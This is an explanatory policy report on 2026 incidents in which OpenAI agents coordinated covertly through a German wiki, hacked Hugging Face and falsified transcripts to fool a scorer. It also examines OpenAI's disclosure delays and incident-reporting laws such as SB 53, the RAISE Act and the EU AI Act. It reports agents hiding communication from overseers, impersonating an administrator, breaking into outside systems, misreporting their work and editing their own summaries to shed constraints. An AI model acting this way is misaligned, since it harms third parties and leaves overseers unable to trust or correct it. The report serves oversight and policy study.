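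The researchers think the wiki agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) explains that the wiki agents already had access to the web, unlike the Hugging Face attackers. Nobody had asked the wiki agents to attack anything, so since September people can no longer dismiss the summer's break-ins as a natural result of tests that asked models to hack. Developers should therefore expect agents to break rules on ordinary research tasks too.

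### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The researchers had four main kinds of evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

| Evidence | What the researchers found | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| User names | About half suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Weak, because anyone can choose a name |
| Source of the edits | 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service | Moderate, because OpenAI uses Azure but so do many others |
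| Page requests | Within minutes of an edit, OpenAI's page-reading tool usually opened the same page | Strong evidence of OpenAI's models, but customers use the tool too |
| Visits by staff | From June 21, people using 13 addresses registered to OpenAI viewed the site | Strong evidence that someone at OpenAI knew |

The names are even weaker evidence than they look, because some of the agents also posed as one of the site's administrators. The visits by staff are the most important evidence, since the agents stopped a day after the visits began. But only 13 of the visitors' addresses were new ones in blocks registered to OpenAI. The researchers attributed another 42 to employees, noting that these visitors browsed in a very similar way. They called the visitors' addresses "OpenAI-related" in the first version of their report and employees' addresses in a later version at collusion.wiki.

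A customer running OpenAI's models on rented Azure computers could have produced the first three kinds of evidence. The researchers thought this unlikely because the agents had used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for a customer, and because the tasks matched no public test they could find. The staff visits don't completely rule out a customer, since OpenAI could have noticed a customer's agents and cut them off. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

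### What Reuters added

The researchers concluded from the logs that someone at OpenAI had probably seen the pages. They could not tell whether senior people knew, or why nobody had told the public. They also could not read the agents' private reasoning and did not know whether the task was part of training or testing.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried in full, that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

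OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged "investigation of the incident". That denial does not fully answer the four sources, because a lawyer could oppose a wider inquiry while accepting a narrow one. In the comments Reuters published, OpenAI did not deny that officials had known for weeks.

OpenAI said it left the episode out of its August report because the episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face. That is a fair reason, since the researchers also think the two groups of agents were probably separate. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI had not published a separate account of the wiki.

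Mowshowitz calls the silence a cover-up. He also points out that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach could not have included the wiki, because the period it covered began on June 26, four days after the agents stopped. OpenAI had tied that date to the takeover of its Artifactory server. There is good public evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki and did not disclose it, but the evidence about its motive comes almost entirely from Reuters's unnamed sources.

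The length of the disclosure delay depends on whose knowledge at OpenAI counts. If the visitors on June 21 were employees who understood what they were reading, someone at the company knew 75 days before the public did. Reuters' sources spoke only of "weeks", but they were describing how long officials had known. Both accounts could be right if the news took a long time to reach the officials, as seems to have happened with the agents' message board on Artifactory.

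### A missed warning before the Hugging Face breach

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. The timing gives her view some support. On June 26, the wiki received visits from 33 of the addresses the researchers attribute to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff found the messages on Artifactory and let the run continue.

However, public disclosure would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to stop or redesign its tests within about two weeks. Telling the on-call staff would have been faster and probably more useful. They might have taken the messages on Artifactory more seriously if they had known that other agents had just used a public website in the same way. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told them.

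### What the reporting depended on

The public account depended on both Reuters and the researchers. Outsiders could check the event that Reuters's unnamed sources described only because the researchers had published the messages. Without those sources, the researchers would have had to infer from a pattern of visits what OpenAI knew.

Reuters also had the staff and contacts to test the findings. It asked outside academics to comment. One of them, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, thought the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this. Reuters and the researchers refused OpenAI's request to read the full report before publication. The refusal prevented OpenAI from publishing its own version first, but it also made it harder for the company to point out mistakes in time.

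The publicity led more people to search for other sites the agents had used. On the day of publication, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, noted hints that many other wikis were involved. Five days later, Reuters reported that investigators had found more than 10 further sites, often by matching strings of data or user names with those on the German wiki. Reuters could not verify each claim, but all the investigators it interviewed agreed that there were more than 10. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a version of the same story, mentions six independent investigations and adds that the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

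### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI posted its confirmation on X on September 5, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints it in full. OpenAI wrote that it had considered the wiki incident an example of misalignment (models not acting as their developer intended), similar to examples it had already shared. It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and discussed it in documents such as system cards. But it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and security incidents have a procedure for informing victims and the public quickly.

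The label OpenAI chose therefore had a large effect on how soon outsiders heard about the incident. If OpenAI had only described such behaviour in general terms in a system card, DseWiki's administrator would not have learned whose agents were filling the site. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that there was no clear standard for reporting this kind of incident.

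OpenAI did not explain when it had learned of the episode. It did not immediately answer questions about what it knew or why it had waited (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). The European Commission later confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, but did not say when (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

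On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six more cases. In one, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public website. In another, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file and tried to cite it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* adds that OpenAI found 27 instances of models editing the summaries they used to continue their work, including one in which a model tried to shed its normal constraints. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these edits, because they left traces only inside OpenAI.

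Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case and ask the company to publish it. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether the case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and OpenAI may publish before the investigation ends. This improves on what OpenAI called its "ad hoc" disclosure, but the company's own technical staff decide what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell which cases they have turned down.

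OpenAI also began searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26. Outsiders could not have run this search, and few of those organisations had appeared in the news.

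Even so, OpenAI was not always the first to discover an incident. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. In the blog post *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, the consultant Januschewsky (2026) stresses that the foundation found the activity itself and that OpenAI apparently learned of it from outside.

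### Staff as a source

Employees can know about an incident that left no public trace and can explain why the company did or did not act, but they take a risk by talking. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes them as safety researchers and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the case involved an alleged leak. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, but other employees would likely weigh these dismissals before calling a reporter, even where the law protects whistleblowers.

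Some employees speak publicly after they leave. In early October, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI because its culture was "broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major releases. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, those reports covered 12 frontier releases, and he also helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

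Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields and, before building much more capable models, to develop new science for making models behave well when nobody is watching.

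OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

Robinson's prediction resembles Perrow's, but Robinson blamed the company's methods, which it could change, rather than the structure of the technology. Because he used his own name, readers can consider his experience and any grievance he might have. But his essay is about culture, so it cannot confirm the Reuters sources' account of what officials knew about one incident.

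### Where this route can fail

Readers cannot judge the position or motives of unnamed sources, and retelling can make those sources' claims sound stronger. Nolan wrote that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters had identified its sources only as people familiar with the matter, and they had described resistance to a wider investigation. Someone who read only Nolan's article would think the evidence of deliberate silencing was much stronger than it is.

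Reports of the incident also contain simple factual errors. In *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that nobody had noticed the agents until late August, but also described moderators deleting their pages in June. The OECD's incident monitor has two AI-generated entries for the episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. A researcher using the monitor to count incidents could count this one twice, both times in the wrong year.

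Agent activity is harder to attribute on sites with less evidence than DseWiki. By September 10, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the new sites had only a handful of posts and that the volunteers had not traced most of them to any company. Agents from different companies could leave similar traces if they had similar tasks, so a resemblance to the German messages does not prove that OpenAI was responsible.

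The largest gap is incidents that leave no public trace. DseWiki was unusually easy to investigate because it saved every edit longer than 64 characters and published its visitors' internet addresses. Other sites kept less, and the researchers could not recover some deleted pages. The agents' message board on Artifactory served much the same purpose as DseWiki, but it was on OpenAI's own server, so outsiders would probably not know about it if OpenAI had not described it.

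## What reporting laws required: California's SB 53 and its counterparts

California's law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the breach. New York, Illinois and the EU have similar laws, but none of them clearly requires a developer to report every case in which its model breaks into someone else's computers.

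### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds:

- Model theft: someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
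- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

Deception is the only kind that a developer must report even if it harms nobody.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

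The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The emergency office (Cal OES) must review what developers send, but the reporting rules give it no power to demand more. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on the office's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office does not have to review those reports.

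The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to report. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they don't.

The legislature exempted these reports from public records requests because, it said, their contents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The office's first anonymised summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. CalMatters points out that the summary will not identify the models involved. So few companies train frontier models that even an anonymous account of a large incident might reveal its source. The office may therefore decide to publish very little.

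### Protection for employees

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the report.

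SB 53 does not protect people who talk to journalists, so an OpenAI employee who told Reuters about the German wiki could not have relied on it. It also leaves out contractors, whom an earlier draft had covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed who is protected.

The remaining protections have some force, so "illusion" is too strong a word. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. But that law may be little help when an incident is alarming but legal, as the use of the German wiki may have been.

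### How the law became so narrow

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), dated two days before that year's session ended, lists the concessions made to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to cases that caused harm. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models used internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.

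Each of these changes made the law easier to pass. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, would sign (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). But limiting incidents to actual harm excluded most of the cases the state could have learned from before a disaster.

### The four categories applied to the breach

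Arnold and Llerena applied the law to the Hugging Face breach in July, shortly after OpenAI's first announcement.

The law counts the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. The agents stole credentials and private code, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries, so the incident does not fit this category.

The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The law's definition of catastrophic harm includes both kinds of conduct, but the damage was far below its $1 billion threshold.

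"Loss of control" in the ordinary sense describes what happened well, but the event does not count under SB 53 because it caused no death or injury.

The answer is less obvious for deception, the remaining category. Arnold and Llerena divided its definition into three conditions, and the breach would have to meet all of them.

One condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now that the outside investigators have found falsified transcripts. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not people, but the program was OpenAI's, and the law does not require the deception to be aimed at a person.

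The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The breach probably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to make models deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only the behaviour a test is designed to elicit.

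Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss and was far from causing mass injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm to some extent. But hundreds of agents had cooperated in a real attack, which might be more worrying than a higher test score. The law does not specify how large the increase must be or who should measure it.

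OpenAI had a good case for not reporting, based on what the public knew in July. The findings about falsified records weakened that case, but the third condition probably still protects the company.

### The state's answer

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

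This aim is reasonable, because a state emergency office has little use for reports about the stolen passwords and faulty servers that AI companies deal with like any other business. But in this case a company's own models had attacked somebody else, and a law could require reports of such attacks without covering ordinary security problems. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports, so his office may not have known about the falsified transcripts.

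Arnold and Llerena identify a more basic problem with the definition, which is that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception, or raised the risk of catastrophe, until they have investigated it. A company's duty to report therefore depends on facts that the report is supposed to help establish. The developer makes the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't.

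Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and he may be right. The bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted without a user's request, within 72 hours of learning about them. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach raised that risk.

### Would a broader law have helped?

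The table shows when reports would have been due if SB 53 had covered any case in which a model reached outside systems or took control of a server against its developer's wishes. It gives deadlines under California's 15-day limit and under a 72-hour limit like the one New York adopted. It assumes that OpenAI had discovered anything its staff knew.

| What staff knew | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
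|---|---|---|
| Agents were reaching the internet, about May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Agents were misusing an internal server, June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Someone had taken control of the server, July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Only the late May observation would have produced a report before then under the 15-day limit, while all three earlier discoveries would have done so under the 72-hour limit.

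A legal duty to report might have helped most inside OpenAI. Staff would probably have had to tell the company's lawyers and senior managers first, and the warning might then have reached the people who later handled the damaged server. A report of a few lines to an emergency office would not have stopped the tests by itself, and the office might not have understood its importance.

A report to the state about the breach itself would have added little. OpenAI's public post of July 21 left out exact dates but otherwise contained more than SB 53 requires, and it appeared two weeks before any report would have been due.

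### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one, which is much closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the changes. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines.

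| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident happened, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, including 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches |
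| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publicity | Reports confidential, with an anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor | Public yearly summary | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

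Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that it defines critical safety incidents exactly as California and New York do. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of whether companies comply. An auditor might notice an incident that a company had failed to report, and neither California's law nor New York's makes that likely.

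New York's law improves on California's in several ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning facts that give them good reason to think so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), so they cannot wait until they are certain. The yearly summary will be public and will include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT can also make rules. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that on November 17 New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

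New York's law sets a shorter deadline but uses the same definition, so it probably would not have required a company to report the Hugging Face breach either.

The EU's definition is easier to meet in some cases, because "serious harm to property" has no billion-dollar threshold and a leak of personal data might count as a violation of fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One likely gap is that the Act generally excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market. If OpenAI's research prototype had attacked Hugging Face without the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

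### Did OpenAI tell the EU about the German wiki?

Several news reports in September suggested, probably wrongly, that OpenAI had notified the EU about its agents' use of the German wiki.

On September 7, journalists asked the European Commission about the wiki. Spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. In the remarks Swissinfo quoted, he did not specify which incident the report concerned, but Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* stated that it was about the wiki.

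Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on September 18, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach but not of the wiki incident. The simplest explanation is that Regnier had been referring to the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is better evidence because it is later and more specific, although OpenAI might have reported the wiki incident after September 18.

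A Commission spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, the public software library that its agents had used in May. RubyGems had stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said its agents had been doing harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws.

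Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That seems likely for the wiki, which people at OpenAI had known about for weeks. RubyGems is weaker evidence, because outside researchers had published their findings only a week before, and the code of practice allows up to 15 days to report some kinds of incident.

OpenAI may also have been right that it had no duty to report the wiki. The agents filled an almost abandoned site with messages, which was a nuisance but perhaps not serious harm to property. Euractiv acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required even the report OpenAI did file.

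The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. By September 1 it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. It can use these requests to ask about incidents that companies chose not to report, which California's emergency office cannot do under SB 53.

### Cruise, 2023: a duty with consequences

In an earlier case, Cruise, a driverless taxi subsidiary of General Motors, had a clear duty to report an accident and left out the most important fact. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with no driver. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

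Since 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles within a day. Cruise filed a report the day after the crash that did not mention the dragging. It also met several regulators on October 3. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise staff played a video of the crash and left the officials to notice the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings.

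California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the complete video on October 13. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. On October 24, the department ordered Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. That order also made the dragging widely known, 22 days after the crash.

| Date | Authority | Action against Cruise |
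|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million penalty |
| November 14, 2024 | U.S. Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive officials. But Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. As with OpenAI, outsiders learned more when people the company had not chosen as investigators could demand answers.

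Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business a year later, citing its cost and the competition.

SB 53's maximum fine is in the same range as Cruise's. But California has nothing for AI models like the driverless permit, which a regulator could withdraw within weeks of losing confidence in the company. Cruise could not have argued that the crash was too minor to report, because the rules plainly covered a collision that put a pedestrian in hospital. A frontier developer, by contrast, can spend a long time deciding whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

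Cruise withheld information despite its duty to report, but the duty made the omission illegal, so the authorities could punish it even though a human driver had caused the original collision. By contrast, OpenAI apparently broke no California reporting rule when it said nothing for weeks about the German wiki. The comparison is limited, because a street accident has witnesses, an ambulance and a police report. If an agent breaks into a database and nobody notices, officials have no independent reason to doubt a company's account or even to ask for one.

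### Proposals to change the laws

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody has suffered harm. More generally, they would require reports of incidents that could teach the government a lot about AI risks, such as a model showing an unexpected ability in hacking or biology, or a serious security failure. They also want the rules to cover unreleased models properly.

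They would give agencies the power to investigate and make detailed rules. An agency could then ask what instructions the agents had, how the company discovered the problem, whether similar incidents had happened before, and when the company planned to resume testing. OpenAI answered some of these questions in its August reports, though SB 53 would not have required it to answer any of them.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. OpenAI now wants the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. On August 3, Hugging Face's Clem Delangue had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

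OpenAI's proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and at least some of the break-ins Anthropic found in its records. It would probably not cover the German wiki, which anyone could edit and held nothing confidential. It would also leave out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems and, very likely, the message board they built there. The proposal would be a real improvement, but it would mostly require companies to report the kind of incident OpenAI had already disclosed voluntarily.

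Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, criticised OpenAI's account of its past support for the law but welcomed the request. He wrote that many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reports that on August 31 the legislature approved SB 813, which would create a system for independent assessments of AI risks but is not about reporting incidents. In November, The Paypers still gave California's deadline as 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report from the same month, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) called SB 53 a critical first step and urged the state to make sure it receives enough information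 about serious incidents.

Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review, with the first due by January 1, 2027, but the review only has to make recommendations on three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These determine which companies the law covers. Lawmakers can also change the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face breach, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to propose a change to it.

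The US still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants Congress to pass one with mandatory safety standards in early 2027. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can already let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warns against simply copying California. It objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, all of which played a part in 2026.

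### Objections to broader reporting

Whether the emergency office would receive too many reports, as it fears, depends on how lawmakers define a reportable incident. The office could easily read short reports on the roughly 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, and a list of them would have been very useful in the spring. If companies had to report every suspicious record, the office couldn't keep up, since Anthropic's first scan alone flagged millions.

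Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting. Companies could report most incidents periodically and send urgent notices only for the most severe. A company still dealing with an incident could send a brief notice and provide details later. Agencies could stop asking for reports of a particular problem once they understood it well.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. This is a weak objection to reporting incidents to the state, at least under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and contain almost no technical detail. OpenAI has published far more about the breach than the law would have required. The objection is stronger against publishing every report in full, particularly if a report describes a security flaw that nobody has fixed. However, confidentiality can leave other potential victims unprotected. Arnold and Llerena would let the government warn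 companies that have the same weakness, which it could do without naming the developer that reported it.

The most serious objection to a broad reporting duty is that it could discourage developers from looking for incidents. California's reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. Anthropic searched voluntarily, found break-ins that the victims had missed, and then faced questions from Congress. If each discovery also brought a legal duty and a possible lawsuit, another company's lawyers might advise against searching. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that attach reporting duties to risk assessments without requiring the assessments to be thorough.

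Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to look for incidents. OpenAI's proposal would make monitoring compulsory, and the EU's AI Act already obliges providers to track and document serious incidents. A law could also treat companies more leniently when they find and report their own incidents promptly, and save its largest penalties for companies that hide them. American aviation has long worked partly this way. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

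New York's rule may also help a little, because the time limit for reporting starts when a company has good reason to suspect an incident. Staff therefore cannot delay a report by leaving an alarming record half-read. The rule does not help with records that nobody has opened, and Anthropic's incidents were in such records for up to seven months.

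## What legislators and attorneys general obtained

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and it gave California's emergency office no power to demand more information than a company chose to send. But members of Congress, a city council and a group of attorneys general questioned OpenAI between August and October 2026. Most of what they made public was already known. The clearest exception came from California's attorney general, who had the legal power to compel answers.

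### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

A company can ignore a letter from a member of Congress if it is willing to take the bad publicity. It doesn't have to answer a letter from a committee chair either, but the chair may be able to follow up with a subpoena, and knowingly lying to a committee's investigation is a federal crime.

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to appear and testify. A Senate committee chair usually needs either the senior minority member's agreement or a majority vote to issue one. If the recipient refuses, the Senate can refer the case for prosecution or ask a federal court to enforce the order. Both take time, and prosecutors can decline the case.

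State attorneys general can move faster than legislators because consumer protection and business laws commonly let them issue subpoenas during an investigation, without a vote. A company can ask a court to narrow a subpoena. What an attorney general collects usually stays confidential until the state sues or settles, so the state may know a lot months before the public does.

| Instrument | Must the company respond? | Main risk for the company |
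|---|---|---|
| Letter from one member of Congress | No | Bad publicity |
| Letter from a committee chair who is investigating | No | Prosecution for a false answer, or a subpoena |
| Invitation to a hearing | No | Perjury, if its witness takes an oath and lies |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes, though enforcement is slow | Contempt proceedings |
| Attorney general's subpoena | Yes, unless a court limits it | A court order, then penalties |
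| Demand to preserve records | No reply needed | Penalties for destroying evidence |

Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but the oath does not make them volunteer information, and it does not help if the company has sent someone who does not know the answer.

### Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

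The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, opened an investigation. He asked Meta for drafts of the rules, the names of the people responsible for them, and what the company had told regulators about protecting young users.

On September 16 his subcommittee heard from three parents. Two had lost teenage sons to suicide, and the third's son was in residential treatment after harming himself. They blamed ChatGPT and Character.AI's chatbots, not Meta's. No company executive testified. All three families had sued, so much of their evidence was already in court papers, but the hearing brought it to far more people.

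Several things changed around this time:

- Two weeks after Hawley opened his investigation, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by chatbots.
- On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT.
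- In October, California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill to keep minors away from AI companions.

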